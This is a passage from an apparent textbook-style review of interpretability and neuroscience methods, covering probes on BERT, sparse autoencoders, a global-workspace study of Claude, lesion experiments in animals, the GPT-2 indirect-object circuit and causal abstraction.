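The network was BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. Deleting any direction might impair the model, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's accuracy was 94 per cent before they deleted anything.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | BERT's accuracy afterwards | After deleting random directions |
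|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT apparently relied on parts of speech, because removing information about them did far more damage than removing random directions. Removing information about where phrases start did no harm, even though a probe could read it well. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage, though six is a small sample.

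Elazar and colleagues also concluded that grammatical dependency was important to BERT, but their evidence is weak. The version of BERT they used has 768 activations per word at each layer, so deleting 738 directions left only 30, and deleting as many random directions was nearly as harmful. When they gave the correct dependency labels back to the network and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered only to 74 per cent. They acknowledged that the procedure must have removed other information too.

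The finding about phrases is also less general than it looks. The researchers removed the information just before the output, and suggested that BERT might have used it in earlier layers. BERT was also given the words it was predicting, which is why its accuracy started so high. When the researchers hid those words, accuracy was 57.7 per cent before anything was removed. Removing the information about phrase starts lowered it to 56.9 per cent, and removing random directions lowered it to 57.5 per cent. The effect is tiny, but it means whether BERT seems to use a property can depend on the task.

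### Finding features without choosing them first

A probe can find only properties that someone has thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders let researchers search without a list of labels. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild its input, in this case the activations x from one layer of a language model. It first converts x into a longer list of feature strengths, f, and then uses f to produce an approximation of x:

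f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

W, D, b and c are numbers learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so the approximation x̂ is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus the constant c. In a standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero so that a few features account for each activation. Shrinking f and enlarging D would lower the penalty without making f sparser, so researchers usually fix the length of each column of D. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features.

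Suppose a model's activation for a red square is (2, 2). An autoencoder with a "red" feature in the direction (1, 0) and a "square" feature in the direction (0, 1) can rebuild it by giving each a strength of 2, for a total of 4. If the autoencoder also has a "red square" feature in the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), it can rebuild the same activation with that feature alone, at a strength of about 2.8. The penalty on total strength therefore favours the single feature. The training objective does not depend on whether the language model treats red and square as separate.

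### Labels as bridging assumptions

The autoencoder provides directions and strengths but no meanings. To label a feature, a researcher usually collects the passages that activate it most strongly, and a person or another language model describes what those passages have in common. If they all come from contracts, the label might be "legal language". The label is a bridging assumption because it links a number inside the network to a term that a functional theory could use.

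Researchers can score a label by testing whether it predicts the feature's activity on new text. For example, they might give a language model the label and have it predict which of 1,000 passages activate the feature. If the feature is active in 50 passages and the model picks 60, of which 40 are correct, it has found 80 per cent of the active passages, and 67 per cent of its picks are correct.

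A low score is evidence against the label, while a high score supports an associative law like the one linking amygdala activity to fear. But the feature might instead respond to formal words such as "hereby", which are common in contracts, so the label "formal vocabulary" might score just as well. A label based on the examples that activate the feature most strongly may also describe its weaker activity badly. Even if "legal language" describes exactly when the feature is active, the score doesn't show what the network does with the feature.

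An untrained network can serve as a baseline, as random labels do for a probe. Its weights are random, so it has learned nothing about law, but its activations still depend on the words it receives. An autoencoder could therefore find a feature in it that responds to legal words, and a label for that feature could score well. A high score for a trained network's features is evidence of something it learned only if features from an untrained network score lower.

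### Whether another autoencoder finds the same features

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether autoencoders reveal the basic units of a network's computation, as some researchers had hoped. It defines such units as a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further. To test completeness, the researchers combined features from autoencoders of different sizes, and found that smaller autoencoders miss some information that larger ones capture.

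To test whether features could be divided into simpler ones, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. Many features from large autoencoders turned out to be combinations of features from a smaller one, as "red square" is a combination of "red" and "square". The list of features therefore depends partly on how many features the researcher allows the autoencoder to learn.

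Autoencoders of the same size can also learn different features when different random seeds set their starting values. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports how many features recurred across seeds after training on a billion tokens. About 64 per cent recurred when the autoencoder kept the 64 strongest features for each activation, about 56 per cent when it kept 128, and almost none when it kept 256. A researcher who trains only one autoencoder could therefore base an explanation on a feature that would not appear in another run.

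*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests that the unstable features are not simply noise. The researchers compared the directions of stable and unstable features and found that the unstable ones were concentrated in a space with fewer dimensions. The individual directions varied from run to run, but the space largely recurred.

Two autoencoders may locate some information in the same part of the activation space but divide that part into different features. Similarly, one person might describe positions on a flat map by distance north and east, and another by distance north-east and north-west. The two descriptions share no directions, but they cover the same map, and anyone can convert one into the other.

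This limits which theories the features can test. If a theory implies that a network stores certain information in a particular subspace, a result that recurs across runs can support it. If the theory also implies that the network has a separate unit for "legal language", a feature from a single run is poor evidence for that unit, because another run might divide the same space differently. Anderson's pictures and propositions raised a similar problem.

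Autoencoders can still be useful even if their features are not basic units, as Leask and colleagues themselves argue. They recommend choosing an autoencoder's size to suit the task. A researcher looking for passages about fraud can use a feature that reliably responds to fraud, even if some other autoencoders lack it.

Researchers can also identify doubtful features without training many autoencoders. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* describes a method that predicts stability from six statistics of a single run. It ranks a stable feature above an unstable one about 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for a prediction based only on how often each feature is active.

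### A theory of consciousness applied to a language model

A more ambitious use of internal measurements is to test whether a whole psychological theory applies to a network. According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the mind consists largely of specialised processes that run in parallel without awareness. People become aware of information when it enters a shared workspace, which has limited capacity and broadcasts its contents to the other processes. They can then report the information and reason with it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example that people do not notice the processing that adjusts their posture, but can describe an image that comes to mind.

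Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Anthropic's Claude models contain something that works in much the same way. They make no claim about whether the models have experiences. Most of their results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

To apply the theory to a transformer, the researchers needed a bridging assumption. They started from the idea that people can report what is in the workspace, and looked for representations that the model is disposed to put into words. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

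J = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)]

Here h(ℓ, t) is the list of activations at layer ℓ for token t, and h(final, t′) is the list at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a tiny change in the first list alters the second. E averages this derivative over positions in 1,000 texts to give J. The averaging is meant to separate what the model could output in many contexts from what it happens to output in one. Combining J with the model's output step gives a direction for every token in its vocabulary. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens.

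When Sonnet 4.5 processed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the predicted answer to 70 per cent of 50 similar questions.

The theory also implies that routine processing can continue without the workspace. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered French when asked to name the language, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. These tests could have failed, because the researchers had chosen the directions only for their link to speech. The directions also accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations, so a search for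 only large signals could have missed them.

### The structural tests

The researchers then looked for three structural signs of a workspace. One was a position between input and output. In the first third of the network, the lens showed almost nothing meaningful. From about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through, it showed abstract words that often persisted from one token to the next. In the last layers, it mainly showed the word the model was about to produce.

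The lens might work badly in early layers, so the researchers also ran a test that didn't rely on it. They blended the input embeddings of two country names in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activations shifted gradually with the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, they switched abruptly from one country to the other. Workspace theorists call such a sudden change ignition, and expect it when information enters the workspace.

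Another sign was limited capacity, with about 25 of the lens's directions typically active at once. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed about six of the earlier words at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. When the model read an 80-word list of animals, the lens showed nearly all of them within the first few words, including ones the model had not reached yet. The researchers concluded that the model was representing the category.

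Capacity is a weak test because the theory doesn't determine which of these numbers to compare with the human limit. Most estimates of human working memory capacity are three or four items. A researcher could choose 25 and find a difference, or six and find a rough match. If the theory requires only that capacity be limited, both results fit it.

The third sign was broadcasting. In the middle layers, the network's ordinary units amplified the lens's directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. Attention heads copy information between tokens, and the researchers identified the 1 per cent of heads that passed on these directions most strongly and accurately. When they inserted a concept into the activations, the model normally reported it 54 per cent of the time. Disabling these heads reduced the rate to 9 per cent, while disabling random heads did not lower it.

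### What the commentators accepted

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond and published their replies together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, call the finding a landmark, but they also list ways a transformer differs from the brain. It has no loops that keep activity going within a single pass, and its workspace would share units with other processing instead of having its own.

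In their first draft, they also objected that nobody had demonstrated ignition in the model, and they described how to test for it, by checking whether responses switch at a threshold in the workspace but change gradually in earlier layers. The experiment with blended countries came afterwards and largely matched this prediction, which makes it better evidence than a resemblance noticed after the fact. But a network without a workspace might also have to settle on one country before it could continue the sentence, so the result doesn't strongly favour the theory over that explanation.

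In their part of the commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long separate three claims that the evidence might support. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, and they think the study strongly supports it. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. They see signs of this but are not convinced. The strongest is that the stream is the kind of workspace the theory describes, one that connects specialised modules. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show the model has such modules.

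Butlin and his co-authors also question the evidence for broadcasting. The lens selects directions that influence the model's later output, so their unusually large effects inside the network are not very surprising. They might have these effects through many unrelated mechanisms. The figures for attention heads are averages, so each head might carry only some of the directions.

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, offers a simpler account in his commentary. A model that solves a problem in several steps has to store the intermediate results, and if many parts of the network need the same result, storing it in a consistent direction is efficient. Nanda calls this a working memory. His team reproduced the study's core findings on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and he considers the evidence for such a memory overwhelming. He is less sure about the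 structural details and takes no strong position on the comparison with a global workspace.

The successful swaps of "spider" and "ant" do little to decide between these accounts, because they should work in either a working memory or a global workspace. Competition for entry could be more informative, since a workspace should admit some contents at the expense of others. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model could hold two concepts at once but had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while holding another concept. An ordinary memory with limited capacity might show the same interference. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how information gets in, which nobody has yet worked out.

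## What changing a part of the system shows

An experimenter can change one part of a system to find out whether the rest depends on it. If an engineer pads the cash register's rattling drawer and the register still adds correctly, it doesn't use the rattle to add.

Hu and colleagues separate four questions that researchers often run together: whether a system contains some information, whether it uses that information, what operation is performed by the part that carries the information, and how the operations of different parts depend on one another. Decoders and probes test only whether the information is present. Disabling a part can show that the system relies on it. To identify the part's operation, researchers need an intervention for which rival accounts predict different effects. To learn how the operations of different parts depend on one another, they usually have to intervene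 on several parts, separately and together.

These inferences need their own bridging assumption, that the intervention changed only what the experimenter meant to change and the rest of the system carried on as before. In experiments on songbirds and on a language model, this assumption failed in opposite directions.

### Damage in patients

Neuropsychologists cannot damage people's brains on purpose, so they study patients with brain damage from a stroke or disease. If a patient can understand speech but not produce it, production may depend on a separate process, or it may be harder. A double dissociation, in which another patient with damage elsewhere shows the opposite pattern, helps rule out the second explanation. If both abilities drew on a single resource and production needed more of it, damage could impair production alone but never comprehension alone.

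*Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology* (Silveri, 2025) gives the classic example, from the nineteenth-century physicians Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke. Damage towards the back of the lower left frontal lobe impairs language production, and damage towards the back of the left temporal lobe impairs comprehension. If each kind of damage spares the other ability, the two abilities are independent and rely on different parts of the brain.

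The inference assumes that the mind consists of modules that pass results to one another but otherwise work independently. It also assumes that everyone's mind and brain are organised the same way. Otherwise, two patients could differ for reasons unrelated to their injuries. The inference can fail when no part is specialised for the abilities in question, as with the microprocessor, where no transistor is specialised for a particular video game.

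Strokes are also imprecise interventions. The damage follows the blood supply rather than the boundaries between functions, and it often severs fibres that connect distant areas. Strokes seldom reach the left temporal pole, at the front tip of the temporal lobe, so researchers added it to the brain's language network only recently, after studying people with semantic dementia.

Silveri prefers evidence from degenerative diseases like this one, because each tends to attack a particular network and researchers can compare many patients with similar damage. Patients whose semantic dementia mainly affects the left temporal lobe have trouble naming things and understanding words, while those with mainly right-sided damage have trouble recognising faces. But these diseases progress slowly, which may give the brain time to adapt. In animals, researchers can try to avoid this problem by briefly silencing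 a region and testing the animal immediately.

### Silencing a region and destroying it

*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) compared the two kinds of intervention in zebra finches, which learn a courtship song with a fixed sequence of syllables. Researchers believe that a brain region called HVC controls the song's timing. HVC receives excitatory input from another region, Nif.

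The researchers injected five birds with a drug that temporarily silences neurons in Nif. The birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were variable and unstructured, like the babbling of young birds. Injecting the drug slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, did not have this effect, so the change in song was probably not caused by the drug leaking into HVC. Yet when the researchers permanently destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds, the birds began singing again two days later, with songs much the same as before.

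The first result suggests that Nif helps to produce the song, but the second suggests that it does not. To explain the discrepancy, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side. In the four birds that lost more than 80 per cent of it, activity in HVC dropped sharply. The birds resumed singing after about an hour, but some of their songs were badly degraded. By the second day, their songs and the average pattern of HVC activity during singing had returned to normal.

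HVC could therefore produce the song without Nif, but not immediately after losing Nif's input. Practice could not explain the recovery of the birds that lost Nif on both sides, because they had not sung in the meantime. The researchers suggested that neurons in HVC had become easier to excite, making up for the missing input. They simulated HVC as a chain of neuron groups, each triggering the next. Removing the input slowed the simulated songs and often cut them short, as had happened in the real birds before they recovered.

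Rats gave similar results. Five rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and silencing part of their motor cortex with a drug severely disrupted this skill. But other rats performed it well when researchers first tested them five to ten days after destroying the same area. One rat that took part in both experiments failed under a low dose of the drug but performed normally ten days after researchers destroyed the area.

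Otchy and colleagues call a region permissive if a behaviour needs its activity at the time but gets no essential information from it. A cash register's power cable is permissive because the register can't add without it, but the cable does no arithmetic. An instructive region contributes information or computation that the system cannot get elsewhere. Nif appears to be permissive for singing a learned song, though it may be instructive when a young bird is learning one.

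This definition leaves out cases where two regions hold the same information and the system normally uses both. Neither region counts as instructive, because each could replace the other. Permanent damage to just one would make it look unimportant. *Methods matter*, a guide to such techniques in animals, describes a case like this in the control of eye movements. Electrically stimulating either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, makes the eyes move. Destroying one of them causes only a brief impairment, but destroying both causes a lasting one.

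The length of an intervention can also matter. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, researchers aimed light at the endings of Nif's fibres in HVC for 200 milliseconds while birds were singing. The light had altered HVC's firing in anaesthetised birds, but it did not measurably change the songs. The disturbance may have been too brief or too weak. *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, was not surprised that temporary and permanent changes had different effects, since the brain operates on several time scales.

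### One hemisphere or both

Researchers can learn how parts depend on each other by comparing interventions. In one task, a mouse uses its whiskers to feel where a pole is, waits for a second or two, and then licks to the left or right for a reward. During the wait, the activity of neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex, an area at the front of each hemisphere, predicts which way the mouse will lick.

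Hu and colleagues list three ways the mouse might maintain this activity. If each hemisphere maintained it alone, briefly silencing one should erase the plan there for the rest of the trial and leave the other unaffected. If each needed the other, silencing one should erase the plan in both. If each held its own copy and could share it, the silenced hemisphere should recover the plan from the other.

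In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) silenced the premotor cortex in one hemisphere of mice. Its activity quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both hemispheres, the pattern did not return, so the information that restored it in the first case had come from the other hemisphere. In mice whose hemispheres they had surgically disconnected, each hemisphere could still maintain the activity alone.

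Researchers would have learned less from either experiment alone. If they had only silenced both hemispheres together, they would have learned that the plan depends on this area but not how the two sides interact. If they had only silenced one hemisphere, they could not have ruled out that a third area had restored the plan.

Chen, Kang and colleagues later found that this organisation varies between mice. In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks* (2021), they recorded from both hemispheres while silencing one at a time. In some mice, each hemisphere kept the plan while the other was silent. In others, silencing the right hemisphere had little effect on the left, but silencing the left abolished the plan in the right, and the plan did not recover in either hemisphere.

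The mice had felt the pole with their right whiskers, which send signals mainly to the left hemisphere. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right hemisphere became dominant. So the assumption that all brains have the same organisation can be wrong even for animals of one species performing one task. The arrangement researchers find may partly reflect how they set up the task.

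The three hypotheses were also incomplete, because they concerned only the two hemispheres. *Light Up the Brain*, a review of experiments that control neurons with light, describes one in which researchers silenced the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, while mice were waiting to respond. This almost stopped firing in the same frontal area, and silencing the frontal area greatly reduced firing in the thalamus. A hemisphere that maintains a plan without the other therefore seems to do so through a loop that includes the thalamus. Li and colleagues' experiments favoured one account of how the hemispheres interact, but they did not identify everything that keeps the plan going.

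### Ablation, patching and steering

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides interpretability methods into those that observe a network and those that alter it. Researchers commonly alter networks in three ways.

Ablation removes a part's contribution by replacing its output with a fixed value, usually zero or an average. If performance falls, the network depended on something in that output.

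Activation patching copies a part's activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose a researcher thinks that one part of a language model stores the carried one when the model adds 36 and 59. If the researcher replaces that part's activations with those from a run on 36 + 51, which involves no carry, the theory predicts that the answer will change from 95 to 85. A model that retrieved a stored total would have no carry to replace, so there would be no particular reason to expect 85. A specific wrong answer is therefore better evidence of what a part does than a general drop in accuracy, which damage to almost any important part could cause.

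Steering adds a direction to a network's activations to change the output in a chosen way. Lampinen and colleagues used it to reverse a network's answers about a hard feature. Steering shows that a direction can influence behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the network normally uses that direction, because strong steering can produce activations that no ordinary input would. Stimulating the frontal eye field has the same limitation. The resulting eye movement shows that the region can move the eyes, but not that it does so whenever an animal looks around.

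### A circuit for choosing a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. One simple way to find it is to identify the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. The researchers wanted to know whether the model does something like this.

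They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. A logit is the score the model gives to a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. A head is a unit of the attention step that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on and what it copies from them. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that take part in the task and sorted them into seven classes.

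| Class | Number of heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token, induction and previous token heads | 9 in total | Detect that "John" has appeared before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are disabled |

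To find the heads, the researchers used a version of patching called path patching, which changes what one head sends along a chosen route and leaves its other routes unchanged. They took the replacement activations from the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. They began with the direct routes to the model's output. Replacing what three heads sent along these routes greatly reduced the logit difference, so the model was using something those heads sent.

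The researchers needed other tests to show what the heads were doing. The three heads attended mostly to "Mary". The researchers then calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. These results support the claim that the heads copy whichever name they attend to.

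Working backwards, Wang and colleagues looked for heads that affected where the name movers attended, and found the four S-inhibition heads. When they patched these heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads could be steering the name movers away from the name "John" or away from whatever name is in that position. They built sentences that separated the two possibilities, and found that both signals had an effect but position mattered more.

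The next experiment tested where the position signal came from. Patching the duplicate token and induction heads with activations from sentences that had a different position signal reduced the logit difference at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Activations from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. The heads therefore pass on where the repeated name first appeared, but very little about which name it was. This internal measurement distinguished between two theories of what the heads represent because the theories predicted different results. The bridging assumption was that the intended signal was the only difference between the sentences that mattered to the task.

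The induction heads show why a component's role should not be inferred from a familiar name. Earlier work had found that such heads help continue repeated sequences by predicting B after "A B … A". In this circuit, their output instead helps indicate where a name first occurred.

### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues disabled the three name movers together to check that they had found all the heads that copy names. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had begun copying the name, and the researchers called the eight with the strongest effect "backup name movers". Before the name movers were disabled, four of the eight had behaved much like them, while others had copied both names equally or had favoured "John".

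Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. Because heads downstream compensated, a researcher who had only ablated GPT-2's name movers would have concluded that they did almost nothing, although they had the largest direct effect on the answer in the intact network. Suddenly silencing Nif in the songbirds caused the opposite error. It upset a region downstream, which made Nif look more important than it was.

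The two systems also compensate on different timescales. HVC took hours or days to adjust, so researchers could observe the disturbance before it faded. GPT-2's backup heads respond within a single run, without any change to the model's weights. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks that can work without them, but they did not test this. Hu and colleagues cite later work by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda, who found that self-repair is partial and varies between inputs, so researchers cannot correct the results of an ablation by adding a fixed amount.

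Path patching avoids part of the problem, because it can measure what a head sends directly to the output before its absence changes what other heads do. Researchers can also disable several parts together, as they did with the two structures that control eye movements. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2's ordinary units, which their explanation does not cover. The model still performed well when they disabled these units in any single layer after the first, but it could not do the task when they disabled them in all of those layers.

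### Whether the circuit is complete

Wang and colleagues also tested the 26-head circuit as a whole. They ablated all the other attention heads and found that the circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. They call this measure faithfulness.

A faithful circuit can still be a poor account of how the network is organised. Suppose a network contains two separate circuits for a task and answers correctly if either one works. An explanation that mentions only one of them would be perfectly faithful. To expose the omission, researchers can disable the circuit they know about in the full network and see that it still succeeds. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a test of completeness. For any set of heads K within the proposed circuit C, removing K from C should leave about the same performance as removing K from the whole model M:

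|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small

Here F is the average logit difference. With 26 heads, there are too many sets to test them all. The gap was small when the researchers chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads, but when they searched for sets that maximised it, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original score. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation, so part of the model's organisation remained unexplained.

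The researchers also tried a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while their own circuit's differed by 0.46. The simpler circuit was therefore better by faithfulness alone, but removing random sets or whole classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete. How closely a circuit reproduced the model's behaviour did not determine which account of the model's parts was better.

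### The choice of replacement and score

The result of an ablation or a patch depends on what the researcher substitutes for the original activation. Suppose a head outputs 11 when the first name is the repeated one and 9 when the second is, and a later part of the network subtracts 10 and checks whether the result is positive. Replacing the head's output with its average, 10, leaves the later part with 0 and no information about which name is repeated. Replacing it with zero leaves −10, a much stronger signal for the second name than the usual −1. The network might then fail because the later part received a misleading signal, rather than because it lacked the head's information. Wang and colleagues found that setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, and they used averages instead.

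The average also has to come from suitable sentences. Every sentence in the task repeats a name, and the model needs that information. An average over those sentences would preserve it, so the researchers averaged over sentences with three different names. They averaged each sentence template separately to preserve information about grammar. These choices affect what the experiment removes, and therefore which claim it tests. A part could seem unimportant only because its replacement still contained the information the part normally supplies.

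Hu and colleagues cite a study by Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda which found that the results of activation patching depend on the measure of performance as well as the replacement. One reason is that a patch can lower the logits of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount. The difference between them then stays the same, but the probability of "Mary" falls because other words become more likely. A researcher would therefore see an effect when measuring probability but not when measuring the logit difference.

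Even the model's ability at the task depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time, but that the correct name's average probability is only 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent on the task. The prompts may also have differed, but a model can easily rank "Mary" above "John" and still give some other word a higher probability than either. The circuit explains how the model chooses between two names, which is a narrower question than how it chooses the next word.

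### Predictions for new sentences

An account of internal parts is more useful if it predicts behaviour that nobody has yet tested. If GPT-2 finds the right name by discarding the repeated one, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the prompt. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

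The prediction could have failed, so its success supports a claim about the algorithm as well as about particular heads. The researchers noted that someone could have found these sentences without studying the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary", which their original analysis did not cover, so the circuit only partly explains the errors.

The circuit might also be specific to one network. Hu and colleagues recommend checking which parts of an explanation still hold when the model or its training changes. They cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly similar across tasks, stages of training and model sizes, although different components carried it out. For a functional theory, the similarity of the algorithm matters more than whether the same heads perform it. In the larger GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of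 heads that directly affected the answer, but some of these attended to neither name, so that model may not follow exactly the same steps.

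## Matching a whole algorithm to a network, and why the match may not be unique

Wang and colleagues built their account of GPT-2 by working backwards from the output, one group of heads at a time. Researchers can also start with a complete algorithm and test whether a network runs it. They first have to say which part of the network corresponds to each variable in the algorithm, such as a running total. This mapping is a bridging assumption, stated precisely enough to test. According to the theory of causal abstraction, an algorithm describes a network if changing the network's parts has the same effects as changing the corresponding variables in the algorithm.

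### Adding three numbers

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the method using a network that adds three digits. One algorithm adds the first two digits and then adds the third to their sum. Another starts with the last two. Both always give the same total, so nobody could tell from the network's answers which one it uses. But their intermediate results differ. If the network follows the first algorithm, some group of its units (a "site") should hold the sum of the first two digits.

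To find out, researchers use a kind of activation patching called an interchange intervention. They copy the site's activations from a run on a source input, say (4, 5, 7), into a run on a base input, say (1, 2, 3). If the site holds the sum of the first two digits, its value changes from 3 to 9. The network then adds the base's third digit, 3, and outputs 12. If the site instead holds the sum of the last two digits, its value changes from 5 to 12. The network then adds the base's first digit, 1, and outputs 13.

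The source must be chosen carefully, because some sources lead both algorithms to predict the same output. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the calculation with (4, 5, 6), for which both predict 12. The source (4, 5, 7) separates the two algorithms, but an output of 13 would still be ambiguous, because a site that held the first digit plus the third would also produce it. The table gives the predicted outputs for the base (1, 2, 3) and three different sources.

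| What the site holds | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 7) | Source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plus second | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Second plus third | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| First plus third | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| Third only | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The last source distinguishes all four because its digits exceed the base's by 1, 2 and 4, so each combination of these differences adds a different amount to the total.

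Researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs. The interchange score is the share of pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. If 930 of 1,000 pairs match, the score is 93 per cent. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) and other papers call this score interchange intervention accuracy.

A wrong algorithm also gets some matches by luck. Suppose the site really holds the sum of the last two digits, but a researcher thinks it holds the sum of the first two. The prediction will still be right if the first and third digits change by the same amount from the base to the source, which happens in about 7 per cent of random pairs. If a network only answers yes or no, a wrong algorithm may be right half the time. A score therefore means little unless researchers know what a wrong algorithm would score.

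The 2021 study also tried the method on a task that people find hard. Networks classified pairs of sentences full of words such as "every", "no" and "not every" by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A network based on BERT was right on 88 per cent of new pairs, and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on 46 per cent. The researchers compared both networks with an algorithm from logic that works out how each phrase in one sentence relates to its counterpart in the other, then combines these relations step by step. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT network partly followed the algorithm and that the LSTM did not. This was a real test because the algorithm could have failed to match either network, but the partial match leaves some of BERT's success unexplained.

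*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) also studies addition, using GPT-2 small and sums of three numbers between 1 and 10. The candidate algorithms include one for each pair of numbers that the model might add first, and the researchers compared them layer by layer. They point out that there are infinitely many candidates, because anyone can add useless steps to an algorithm without changing its answers. When each candidate matches the model only part of the time, they propose combining several.

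### A network that matches both algorithms

Two algorithms can also match the same network perfectly. Suppose a network has three units in its middle layer. Unit p holds the first digit plus the second, q holds the second plus the third, and r holds the second alone. The output is p + q − r, the sum of the three digits, with r subtracted because p and q both include the second digit.

For the base (1, 2, 3), p is 3, q is 5 and r is 2. Replacing p with its value for the source (4, 5, 7) gives 9 + 5 − 2 = 12, as the first algorithm predicts. Replacing q instead gives 3 + 12 − 2 = 13, as the second predicts. The rest of each algorithm matches too. In the first, q and r together represent the third digit, which equals q − r, and in the second, p and r together represent the first digit, which equals p − r.

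The question of which pair of digits this network adds first has no single answer. A more detailed algorithm, which computes both sums and subtracts the digit counted twice, predicts that swapping r alone will give 3 + 5 − 5 = 3. The two simpler algorithms make no prediction about that swap, because neither has a variable that corresponds to r by itself. Each simpler algorithm is correct about the part of the network's computation it describes, but they leave out different parts.

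### Variables spread over several units

Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own unit. Let s be the sum of the first two digits and z the third digit, and suppose a network stores them as mixtures in two units:

u = 0.6s + 0.8z

v = 0.8s − 0.6z

The network outputs 1.4u + 0.2v, which equals s + z. For the base, u is 4.2 and v is 0.6. For the source (4, 5, 7), u is 11 and v is 3. Replacing only the base's u with the source's gives 15.52, and replacing only v gives 6.48, so neither unit seems to hold anything the algorithm needs. But a researcher who knows the formulas can convert the base's activations back into s and z, replace s with the source's value of 9, and convert the result into u = 7.8 and v = 5.4, which gives an output of 12.

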